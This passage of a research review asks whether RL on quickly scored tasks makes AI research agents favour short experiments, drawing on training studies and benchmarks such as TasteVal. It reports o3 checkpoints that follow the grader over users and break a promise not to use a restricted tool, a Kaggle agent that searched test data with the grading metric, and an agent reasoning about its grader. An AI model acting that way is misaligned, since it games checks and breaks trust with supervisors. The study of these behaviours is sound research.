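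Even without RL, this kind of filtering could bias agents towards short experiments, because an attempt that spends all its time on one long job and submits nothing never reaches the training set. The token limit matters less for a single long run, because an agent writes very little while it waits overnight for a job. But the limit does remove long chains of experiments, and cutting the remaining attempts short probably loses some of the endings, where an agent interprets its last results.

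Another environment, *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), lets agents start training runs that can take hours. Its developers used it to compare existing models under a fixed budget and did not train research agents on it.

Much less is public about the tasks that the largest developers use. The work by Samanta and colleagues appears to be the only detailed account of RL on research decisions with authors from one of these companies, and it describes an experiment, not the training of a released model. No major developer appears to have published what share of its RL goes to research tasks, how long its longest episodes last, whether prompts state the time available, or whether the reward includes a penalty for compute use. A developer that already trains with varied, clearly stated budgets may have avoided the problem without outsiders knowing.

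### RL on research ideas

The study by Si and colleagues is the most informative about research ideas because they ran every idea their model proposed. A language model turns each written idea into code changes, a scheduler finds free GPUs, and a worker runs the experiment and returns the score. The pretraining task is adapted from the nanoGPT speedrun, which times how long a run takes to reach a target loss. Si and colleagues instead gave every run 25 minutes and scored the final loss, so that runs wouldn't differ widely in length. In the post-training task, the model had to improve on GRPO for teaching maths to a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

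The researchers tried two ways of learning from the results. One, evolutionary search, shows the model earlier ideas with their scores and leaves its parameters unchanged. In each round, the model produces part of its batch by combining ideas that beat the baseline and fills the rest with entirely different ideas. The split starts even and shifts towards combinations. They ran ten rounds each with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

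On the post-training task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford class that had the same assignment. On pretraining, it cut the time to reach the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry took 2.1. Most of the ideas were changes to the algorithm. Ideas that only changed settings made up 4% to 41% of the total on the post-training task, depending on the model, and 9% to 31% on pretraining. Sonnet had the highest share on both tasks.

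The researchers trained Qwen3-30B with RL, using GRPO. On the pretraining task, they sampled 128 ideas per round for 68 rounds, which would take up to 29,000 GPU-hours if every run finished. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. On the post-training task, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. The score of the best idea in each round didn't improve on either task.

Meanwhile the ideas became less varied. In the first round, 51 of the 128 pretraining ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one normalisation layer for another or averaging parameters over the course of training. By the last round, 119 did. The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter. Early in training, ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run. The researchers suspect that complicated ideas were harder to implement, and that this led training to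 favour short reasoning.

The rewards explain much of this. The unmodified pretraining code reaches a loss of 3.255, which would earn 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search reached 3.141, which would earn 0.318. A run that crashed earned 0. An ambitious idea as good as the best one therefore has to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn more on average than a safe idea that changes almost nothing. On the post-training task the threshold is 69%, so the reward there penalized risky ideas less. Even at the end of training, the model's average reward on both tasks was lower than the unmodified code would have earned, so it mainly still had to learn to avoid crashes.

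RL made the ideas simpler and less varied and shortened the reasoning behind them, but it could not shorten the experiments, because every run on a task had the same time limit. The model learned to prefer ideas that a code-writing agent could implement reliably. This preference could still put slow-to-check ideas at a disadvantage, since redesigning a component is usually harder than changing a setting. A more capable code-writing agent would weaken this effect, but it would not reduce a preference for speed.

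The model also favoured the two ideas before RL. They made up forty per cent of first-round proposals, which fits a habit from pretraining that RL then strengthened. The experiment used a single prompt per task, so it can't show whether the trained model would propose the same things for a new problem. It also isn't a fair comparison of RL with evolutionary search, because the search used much stronger models and keeps its best result, whereas GRPO raises the average. As remedies, the researchers tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding length, and penalising similar ideas. None clearly helped in the first rounds, and the researchers stopped these trials early.

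### Why the Kaggle programs got faster

Unlike the 25-minute runs, the Kaggle programs in the study by Yang and colleagues could take any amount of time, and the quick ones contributed more updates. The size of that skew is easy to work out. If the model writes program x with probability π(x) and the program takes Δt(x) to run, then in a training period of length T the learner receives about

n(x) ≈ π(x) · T / Δt(x)

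examples of it. A program that runs for one second supplies 115 times as many examples as an equally likely program that runs for 115 seconds, and its share of the updates is larger by the same factor. Multiplying each update by Δt(x) cancels the bias.

The correction improved the agent's best solutions by an average of 3.85%. On one task, it led the agent to gradient boosting, which was slower but scored 0.67, while the uncorrected run settled on logistic regression, which scored 0.62. Average run times still fell during training with the correction. The researchers think this is because high-scoring programs on these tasks tend to be fast. If they are right, the original fall came partly from the skewed updates and partly from sound learning, and a graph of run times cannot show how much each contributed.

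The reward scale probably contributed too. A program that got through every stage but produced no valid submission received about −9.3, while a valid submission received roughly its competition score, usually between −1 and 1. On the text-classification task, the fast method scored 0.64 and a slower one 0.65. Under this reward, the slower method is the better choice only if it is no more than about 0.1 percentage points likelier to fail, for instance by running out of time. As in the study of research ideas, the reward for finishing was much larger than the reward for doing better. Training a research agent on such a reward would teach it to avoid anything that might not finish, including long experiments, even if it had no preference for speed itself.

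Partial credit was meant to address a different problem. Without it, a program that nearly worked earned no more than one that crashed immediately. Adding partial credit raised the best scores by about 22% on average. Without it, the agent sometimes avoided machine learning altogether. In one task, which asked for the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, the agent wrote code that searched the test data directly with the similarity measure used for grading.

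### RL on what to investigate next

The work by Samanta and colleagues is the best evidence that RL with quick scores need not make an agent worse at research. In their system, MIRA, one model reads a curated record of the project so far and either writes a work order for the next investigation or decides to stop. A fresh agent then carries out the order, however many steps it takes, and adds the results to the record. Training updates only the model that writes the orders.

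The reward comes from a quick score, which the researchers call a proxy. Let q̄ₜ be the best proxy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the project has reached after decision t. The reward for decision t is the improvement q̄ₜ − q̄ₜ₋₁. With no discounting, the rewards from decision t to the final decision T add up to

Gₜ = q̄_T − q̄ₜ₋₁.

Suppose the best score is 0.3, the next investigation finds nothing, and the one after that raises the score to 0.7. The investigation that found nothing earns no immediate reward, but the rewards from that point on total 0.4, so training can still credit it for ruling something out. The formula also counts decisions instead of hours, so a ten-minute investigation has no advantage over a ten-hour one unless a time limit interferes.

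The researchers trained on only 100 episodes per type of task, then judged the results with a separate final evaluation that the agent never saw while working. The number of problems solved rose from 50 to 60 out of 100 on finding formulas and from 8 to 10 on discovering physical laws. The trained system beat the untrained one in 58 of 100 paired comparisons on improving small neural networks, but its score on working out causal networks fell from 76 to 48. A single model trained on the other three types of task scored 84 on causal networks, although it had learned to forecast progress partly from data on them.

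Each result comes from one training run, so most of these gains are small enough to be luck. The fall from 76 to 48 is too large to be luck, and it is a warning that quick scores can mislead. But rewarding only success in the final evaluation didn't clearly help. With that reward, the same method solved 65 formula problems, 6 physics problems and 56 causal problems, and won 49 comparisons on neural networks.

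The study shows that checkable tasks can train an agent's decisions about what to try next, which many people regard as the core of research taste, without discounting and without updating the model on every line of code. It does not show what the agent would do if given a choice between a short and a long experiment. The training tasks were small enough to run thousands of investigations, and the neural networks ran on ordinary processors.

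### An agent that stopped answering

RL can also spread behaviour that earns no reward. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for training agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, while the F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 seems better for training because it gives more information, and recent systems of this type mostly use it.

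Training with F1 as the reward was unstable. The score would drop sharply because the agent had stopped answering many questions, though its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. Giving no answer earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the researchers conclude that the model drifted into the easier behaviour of not answering.

Equal scores don't fully explain the collapse. Only answering ever earns more than 0, so averaged over enough episodes, the update should favour answering. Noisy updates may have first suppressed answers to questions the model nearly always got wrong, where the reward didn't correct the change, and the habit of not answering may then have spread to easier questions.

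The researchers fixed it by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the agent made no search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer:

R = F1 − 0.1 · [no search] − 0.1 · [no answer],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The refusals stopped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average exact-match accuracy over seven sets of questions was 39.1% after training on F1 alone, 42.2% after training on exact match and 42.9% after training on F1 with the penalties. The full recipe, called Search-R1++, also changes the prompt and the RL algorithm and reaches 44.2%, against 40.3% for the system it started from.

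An earlier collapse in the same study went the opposite way. When the prompt told the agent to reason before every action, it added more and more sections of reasoning until its performance collapsed. In the ten training steps before that collapse, the number of these sections had a correlation of 0.43 with reward, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. The model that proposed research ideas, by contrast, reasoned less and less. Whether RL makes agents do more or less work depends on what happens to correlate with reward in a particular set-up.

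The fix for the missing answers was simple because the agent should always answer in this task, and a program can check whether it did. But skipping a long experiment is often sensible, so a flat penalty on skipping would discourage good decisions about as often as bad ones.

### Models that side with the grader

The evidence from OpenAI's o3 concerns a much stronger model and a more general habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues asked whether RL had taught o3 to do what its grader rewards even when users or developers want something else. They report the work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and, at greater length, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training, from an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

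A model that serves its users and a model that serves the grader behave identically as long as both parties want the same thing. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, and trained two copies of a checkpoint on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the gap

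rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the grader prefers the opposite.

The user and the grader have opposite preferences in both terms, so a positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. Teaching the model only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because it might reasonably assume that users like the same code.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the parties. It stayed fairly flat when neither party was the grader, as with users and a fictional EU regulation. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using the tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership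 wants honesty, but 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The method also worked when the researchers already knew what it should find. An open model that another group had trained to cheat on its tests had a gap of 86 points on one style of code, up from 33 before that training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, and that the documents may have changed more than the one belief. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking rarer, probably because all of them mentioned honesty. vigji did not find such an effect in Olmo 3, which suggests that not every RL run produces it.

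None of the tests involved choosing experiments. A tendency to satisfy the grader doesn't by itself favour short experiments, because the model's choice depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. But an agent whose graders have always scored it within minutes might well believe that graders reward quick results, and act on that belief even in a project with no grader. Its behaviour would then look the same as that of an agent with a short-horizon preference.

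New information about the grader should change the choices of an agent that seeks reward, but not those of an agent acting from habit. To help tell the two apart, researchers could use the technique of opposite beliefs, teaching one copy of a research agent that graders reward long, decisive experiments and another that they reward many quick ones, then giving both the same project and an ample budget. If both copies still chose short experiments, a belief about graders would be an unlikely explanation.

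### Patience about money

Psychologists and economists measure impatience directly, by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Several groups have put such questions to language models. A common way to summarise the answers is hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount A that arrives after D days is worth

A / (1 + kD)

today. A larger k means less patience.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates (k) below 0.005 in the models they tested, against about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in a month is worth at least $87 now to the models and about $72 to a person. This is the opposite of what a general preference for quick rewards would predict. *Utility Engineering* (2025) also concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future,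 because their choices fit a hyperbolic curve more closely. This is weaker evidence, since a close fit is little indication of how steep the curve is, and the analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

Results are inconsistent throughout these studies. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason at length before answering, made choices that did not follow any normal pattern of discounting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model became less patient when it wrote out its reasoning, while an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient. They also found that adding a fixed pattern to the smaller model's internal activations made long-term answers about 3.4 times likelier relative to short-term ones at the best setting.

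It also isn't clear that the answers express a preference. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained that it had no use for money and had estimated how an impatient human would answer. *EconEvals* (2025) addresses part of this problem by also telling models which interest rate the user wants them to apply. If a model can follow a stated rate but shows a different one when given none, arithmetic mistakes don't explain the difference.

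One test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues is closer to a research budget. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and were told when the money had to be useful by. If that deadline is one to five years away, only the six-month payment can arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model picked the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choices depended more on the order of the options than on their content. Of the 30 models tested, only commercial frontier models such as o3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sensible answers at least 95% of the time. Strong models can evidently take a stated deadline into account, at least when they have only two options and no work to do. That supports the sceptic's view that results from small models may overstate the danger.

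No published study appears to have measured patience in the same model before and after post-training, the stage that includes RL. The nearest evidence is about risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) reports that models became much more risk-averse after alignment training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that further training can change a model's attitude to risk more effectively than instructions can.

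Risk aversion could be mistaken for a short-horizon preference, because a long experiment usually has a less certain payoff. In the earlier example, a 30-hour run had a 40% chance of gaining 20 points, and sweeps gained about 6 points for certain. An agent that values points by their square root, a standard model of risk aversion, would value the long run at 0.4 × √20, or 1.8, and the sweeps at √6, or 2.4. It would choose the sweeps, although the long run gains more on average. With 100 hours, it would have time for three long runs. At least one would succeed 78% of the time, so the agent would value them at 0.78 × √20, or 3.5, and choose them. A risk-averse agent should therefore return to long experiments once it has enough compute to try several, while an agent with a short-horizon preference should not.

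### What the decisive test would now cost

The decisive test would compare equally able copies of an agent, some trained on fast-scored work and others on slow-scored work. None of these studies does this, and no other published study appears to. The Kaggle study included experiments of different lengths but examined only the training tasks. The study of research ideas kept experiment length fixed, and the Meta study compared scores. The o3 study compared checkpoints that differed in how much RL they had received, not in how quickly graders had scored their work.

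The Meta study lowers the estimate of how much compute such a test would need. Samanta and colleagues used 100 episodes per type of task, not 10,000, and 100 eight-hour episodes on one GPU each would take 800 GPU-hours, plus the data for teaching the model to forecast progress. A university group could afford that. But 100 episodes produced small, uneven gains in their study, so 100 may be too few to instil a preference strong enough to measure. If the two copies then behaved alike, the experimenters couldn't tell whether fast scoring is harmless or whether they had trained too little.

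## Benchmarks that give agents a fixed budget

Until somebody trains those copies, the best evidence of how strong agents spend compute comes from benchmarks. Several research groups have given agents a machine-learning problem and a fixed amount of time, then recorded what the agents did. Outsiders can use the results to check whether agents behave as the hypothesis predicts, but not to trace that behavior back to training.

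### How TasteVal works

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, is the most informative of these benchmarks because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, does the engineering for every participant. It isn't told whether it is working for a human or a model. It is not allowed to fill in a vague plan or suggest what to try next, and two other models check the plans and reports to keep the participant's role separate from the engineer's.

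Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions can't leak into training data, but they published a similar task that they left out of the set. The participant gets about 5 billion tokens of uncleaned web text in nine languages and has to select 500 million of them. A fixed script then trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the nine languages. A sensible first experiment would give every language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later selections.

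Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 GPU and up to 120 hours of wall-clock time, and only one experiment can run at a time. Thinking doesn't use up GPU hours. The rules require participants to continue until they have used the whole GPU budget, so an agent can't show impatience by stopping early, only through the experiments it picks.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. At least two experts attempted each task after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. They had no AI help in planning experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task was the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then ran 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task.

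Two measures compare the model's attempts with the expert's. The compute multiplier measures speed, so a model that takes 20 hours to match the expert's score after the full 40 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier ignores speed and compares final scores, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert's final score gets 1.

### Efficiency rose much faster than final scores

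The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant break in that trend. Opus 5.5, the best model, is 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, but its final scores are only 14% better.

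Someone who believes the hypothesis could read this gap as a sign that newer models may have learned to make quick gains in the first few hours and then stop improving, so that they look very efficient without getting much further.

Diminishing returns would produce the same gap with no preference involved. Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, or about eightfold, while the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, or 63%. Suppose that the score grows as a power of effective compute:

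score ∝ (compute multiplier × GPU hours)^γ.

For these two models, γ is then ln 1.63 / ln 8.2, or about 0.23, so each doubling of efficiency raises the final score by about 17%. That is an ordinary return for a research problem where the easy gains come early. The curve in *AutoResearch-RL* was much flatter. Before the break, the two multipliers doubled at nearly the same pace, which suggests the weaker models were still on the steep part of the curve.

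Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's analyses, which recomputes the results as if every attempt had ended earlier, comes closer to separating the two readings. An agent that made fast progress and then stalled would have a large lead over the experts at 10 hours and lose it by 40. Instead, Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 at every cut-off from 10 hours onwards, and Claude Fable 5.1's stays between 1.6 and 2.0.

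Weaker evidence points the other way. The performance multiplier doubles every 10.5 months with a 5-hour cut-off and every 14.6 months with a 40-hour cut-off, so the newer models' progress is somewhat concentrated in the early hours. But the 95% interval for the 40-hour figure runs from 8.4 to 29.8 months, which includes the 5-hour figure.

Within 40 hours, then, plain efficiency explains the gap better than a short-horizon preference does.

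### How the agents spent their 40 hours

Jaffe and Sherburn also counted the experiments that participants proposed and cancelled, and those that the checking model rejected before they ran. Dividing the 40 GPU hours by the number of experiments that passed the check gives their rough average length.

| Participant | Compute multiplier | Proposed per attempt | Rejected | Cancelled | GPU hours per accepted experiment |
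|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (best per task) | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 23.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 25.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 37.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 44.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

On average, the newest models ran longer experiments than the experts did, and they rarely cancelled one. The averages overstate the length of the models' individual runs, though, because Fable 5.1 packs several training runs into one experiment, whereas humans typically change one thing at a time. A 1.7-hour experiment may therefore consist of several short runs. The bundling also explains why Fable seldom gave up on an idea halfway. When it did cancel an experiment, the reason was usually a bug.

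How many runs a model makes also depends on the scaffold. When Opus 4.8 did both the planning and the coding, it made roughly three times as many training runs as when it directed a separate coder, and it submitted its work for scoring about half as often. Its compute multiplier barely changed (0.80 versus 0.84). Treating a high run count as a sign of short-sightedness would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model under the two scaffolds.

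The experts averaged less than an hour per experiment even though they were not trained by RL on ten-minute tasks, so short experiments probably suit the benchmark's tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks that way, with scoring that typically takes under ten minutes and has little noise. They list this among the reasons their results may overstate how good models are at real research.

The strongest evidence against a sprint-and-stall pattern comes from the last quarter of each attempt, after 30 GPU hours. In that period, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts (18 of 42) still improved the test score of their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's (10 of 48). Each model made six attempts per task, but Fable refused one task. Older models such as o1 typically found one working solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. If successive rounds of RL on quick tasks had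 been making agents more short-sighted, Fable, the newer model, should have improved its solutions less often late in its attempts, unless its greater ability hid the effect. The rule about using the whole budget limits this evidence, because nobody knows whether Fable would have continued without it.

Models were clearly worse than people at judging whether a result was real. Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different scores if they start from different random seeds. The people who made the best attempts measured that spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Impatience probably doesn't explain this, because a repeat takes as long as the original run. An agent that cares only about scoreable progress would skip repeats because they use compute without trying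 anything that might raise the score. An overconfident agent would skip them too.

To choose between a safe run and a gamble, an agent also has to forecast the result of each. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, given the task and the results so far. Models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. An agent with forecasts that rough might avoid a long experiment because it lacks the ability to tell whether the experiment is worth running. In a variant that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, the model often wrote down such predictions.

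Fable 5.0 classified 540 final solutions, 30 from each of 18 models, by how far they departed from published work. A "tuned" solution follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines existing parts, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one contains a part that exists nowhere in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 individual experiments, including failures, from the best tenth of attempts. The human experts' final solutions also included no inventions, with 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. There were only about two dozen human attempts, too few to show that people never invent under these conditions, but their results make the limit of 40 hours on one GPU a plausible reason why the agents invented nothing.

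TasteVal contains one experiment that tests checkability rather than speed. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation scores, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with four tasks, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score in view. The models' behaviour is more informative than the size of the drops, because in almost every attempt they built their own test set and optimised against it. A good researcher would do the same, so this doesn't reveal an unhealthy attachment to scores, but it means the models still had a score to optimise after the official one was hidden.

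Jaffe and Sherburn also read 16 attempts by Fable 5.1 and 16 by GPT-6 Astra for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Fable mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of its attempts, usually to decide what the rules would allow, and then took the stricter reading. GPT-6 Astra showed no such signs. Fable's choices in TasteVal may therefore partly reflect its beliefs about who is judging.

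### What two benchmarks mean by impatience

Two other groups explicitly report impatience. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan built ResearchGym from five prominent 2025 conference papers. They removed each paper's own method from its code and asked agents to beat the methods that remained. Their main agent used GPT-5, with 12 hours on one GPU and $10 of model use. It beat the strongest remaining method in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the removed method. On average, the agent finished about a quarter of the sub-tasks.

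Garikaparthi and colleagues compiled their list of faults by reading more than 35 runs, including some by Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They describe "impatience and premature convergence" as a tendency to keep patching the first approach that runs instead of trying others. An agent could search just as narrowly with experiments that each take a week. They also mention a few runs in which a model talked about taking risks to meet the time limit. They don't report how often either fault occurred in each model, so readers can't compare models that had more or less RL.

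Agents sometimes stopped jobs too early and sometimes waited too long. One agent cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes because it took their empty logs as a sign of failure. Another, running in Claude Code, waited about eight hours on a job that had crashed. It noticed that the log's timestamp hadn't changed but decided that the output was probably just delayed. Agents also launched expensive runs before checking that the code was correct, whereas an agent with a settled preference for quick feedback would have checked the code first.

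A task on splitting materials-science text into tokens fits the hypothesis best. The paper's method involved collecting thousands of documents, building a new dataset and training on it. The agents always wrote pattern-matching rules instead, which are quick to test. That may have been the right decision with 12 hours and a dozen sub-tasks, or it may reflect how hard it is for an agent to build a dataset.

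Scores had levelled off after about nine hours, so Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. Scores didn't improve, and the agents spent most of the extra time on retries, even though they had instructions to use all the time available. Either a lasting preference for short-horizon work or a lack of ability could explain this result. The test also started from runs that had already settled on an approach, so it can't show what the agents would have planned if they had known about the full 24 hours from the start.

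The most literal case of impatience is in *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which takes 20 tasks from papers on language models and mostly allows 24 or 48 hours with eight GPUs. In one run, an agent with about 21 hours left started a training job that needed about 10. It wrote that training was very slow and that its time was limited, killed the job, and looked for "a third, simpler approach that might train faster". Wu and colleagues call this shortsighted, which seems fair. But it is a single illustrative trace, and they don't say which model it came from. To prove that the decision lowered the agent's score, someone would have to let the abandoned job finish and compare the scores.

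Their timing data are more systematic. The 20 tasks have an average time limit of about 34 hours, but the agents ran for an average of 5.1 hours with Claude Sonnet 4, 3.6 with Kimi-K2, 2.9 with GPT-5 and 1.9 with GLM-4.5, which is 6% to 15% of the limit. Taken alone, this is the clearest sign in these benchmarks that agents leave budget unused.

Much of the early stopping has ordinary causes. The system ends a run once the agent has used its few permitted submissions, so an agent that submits early also finishes early. On tasks that involved training with a new loss or reward, GPT-5 got stuck in a rapid loop of actions once training began, which ended the run, and GLM-4.5 sometimes stalled before training started. Claude Sonnet 4 waited properly while its jobs ran, and it had both the longest runs and the highest average score, 24 out of 100. But Kimi-K2 ran for longer than GPT-5 and scored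 less than half as much, so run length is a poor guide to the quality of the work. All these models date from 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are much better at keeping long jobs running.

A score and a running time reveal little about when an agent rules out a slow idea. *Beyond Final Scores* tested seven models on 36 tasks and examined how the agents framed and revised their solutions. Records of how agents do this could reveal more than running times, because an agent that treats a problem as a matter of tuning has excluded the slower ideas before it runs any jobs.

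### Limited reach as an explanation

The apple-picking model of Cunningham and Shetty, which explains shallow work without any preference, can be written as an equation. Possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. Humans can reach every apple, and agents can reach only those below a height λ. If the apples are spread evenly, the share still on the tree is

λ · exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H x_H),

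where x_H and x_A are the sums spent on humans and on agents, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each finds apples that are still on the tree. Both humans and agents pick from the lower part of the tree, which is the first term, but only humans pick from the upper part.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and, for the same money, find them ten times as fast as humans do, so λ = 0.5, r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1. After 2.2 units of spending, agents working alone have picked 44% of the apples, and no amount of further spending will get them past 50%. Humans working alone start far behind but overtake the agents at about 6.9 units.

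The cheapest plan is therefore to start with agents and switch to humans when a further unit of spending on either would bring the same return. Cunningham and Shetty show that the switch comes at

x_A = (1 / r_A) · ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H) ],

which is 2.2 units in this example. The model also implies that running an agent twice isn't worth twice as much, because the second run finds the low branches already bare. A stronger model raises λ and brings a new burst of progress, followed by another stall. The plateau in ResearchGym fits this picture, and so do the late improvements in TasteVal, if Fable 5.1 simply reaches higher than GPT-5.

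However, the equation doesn't distinguish an agent that cannot reach the high apples from one that will not try. Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent finds easy, so λ summarizes what agents end up doing. A short-horizon preference that kept an agent away from slow ideas would lower λ and produce the same curve as a lack of ability.

One way to test whether an agent is avoiding a good idea or can't carry it out is to tell it the idea. If it has been avoiding an idea that it could carry out, the hint should close most of the performance gap. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave some of their agents a short description of the method they had removed. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent reached 78.5% accuracy with the hint, compared with 80.4% in the best run without it and 86.8% for the strongest method in the supplied code. On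 a robot-control task, the agent understood the idea, but the data generator at the method's core never produced any data. The hint did help on the tokenisation task, where the agent reached 83% of the paper's score, up from 49% in the best unaided run but still below the supplied baseline.

Wu and colleagues found something similar with Claude Sonnet 4. Hints raised its scores on designing losses and rewards, where the hard part is having the idea. They lowered its scores on every other kind of task, because the agent copied the suggested method rigidly and made coding mistakes. Its average score fell from 24 to 14. Poor execution was therefore a large part of the problem for 2025 models, and the problem is better described as limited ability than as reluctance. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with the strongest agents of late 2026, which make far fewer such mistakes.

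METR's grading of the nanoGPT speedrun is a different check on shallow work because it also covers human contributions. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, METR graded each record by how far from obvious the idea was. Lowering a cap on the model's output values from 30 to 15 counts as shallow, while the Muon optimiser counts as a breakthrough. Shallow and moderate ideas together account for a speed-up of about 21 times out of the 31. Most of the progress humans made was not deep, so an agent that makes shallow improvements may be using an effective approach.

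Four of the records credit an AI agent together with a human, and all four are shallow or moderate. Two of them, a faster library call and a merger of two GPU operations, gained about 1% each. METR notes that the four look much like a random sample of human records from the same months, so they don't show that agents produce fewer deep ideas than people. Nobody has published how closely humans steered these agents, how much compute the agents used, or how many attempts failed.

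Feedback delay can't explain the pattern, because a full training run in the contest now takes under two minutes, no matter how deep the idea it tests.

### What one budget leaves out

TasteVal tests how well agents design experiments on a problem that somebody else has chosen. SnyderBench, a benchmark from November 2026, separates designing a study from picking a question. The distinction matters here because the choice of question often determines whether a project involves ideas that are slow to check. Asking which learning rate is best leads to short runs, while asking whether a new architecture keeps its advantage at a larger scale requires long ones. An agent could avoid every question that needs long runs and still have an excellent compute multiplier.

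The fixed budget is a more serious limitation. The hypothesis is about what agents do when they have more time than quick experiments need, but every attempt in TasteVal gets the same 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn's results for shorter budgets don't solve this, because they come from cutting finished 40-hour attempts short. An agent that planned for 40 hours would have worked differently if it had known it had only ten. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the multiplier always depends on the tasks, the budget, the coder and the experts. They still use the trend to forecast AI progress, assuming that it holds at much larger scales.

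A benchmark like TasteVal could be used for the part of the decisive test that varies the budget. Experimenters would state a budget of, say, 10, 40 or 160 GPU hours in the instructions and record the share of compute that went into the longest training run. If that share stayed flat as the budget grew, while the experts' share rose, the agents would be ignoring time that people use. The cost is modest. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 per GPU hour, six attempts at each of eight tasks with 160 hours per attempt would take 7,680 GPU hours and cost about $19,000 per model, compared with $4,800 for the standard budget. These figures exclude the cost of running the agents.

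The test would also need problems where waiting longer leads to better results, and TasteVal's task criteria tend to exclude them. A task qualifies only if a human expert can do much better than the naive solution within 40 hours on one H100, so a problem that looks hopeless until its hundredth hour would not qualify.

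## Open-ended projects and agents in everyday use

TasteVal and the other benchmarks give the agent a problem and a score, and most allow too little time for ideas that are slow to produce results. A short-horizon preference should be easier to see in projects where an agent has more time and compute than it uses. Three studies from 2026 come close to those conditions.

### Two unpublished papers

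The most open-ended of the three is by Kirgis and colleagues, who call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer, and has to write its own paper on it. The original researchers, who have spent months on the same question, then review the result as they would a conference submission.

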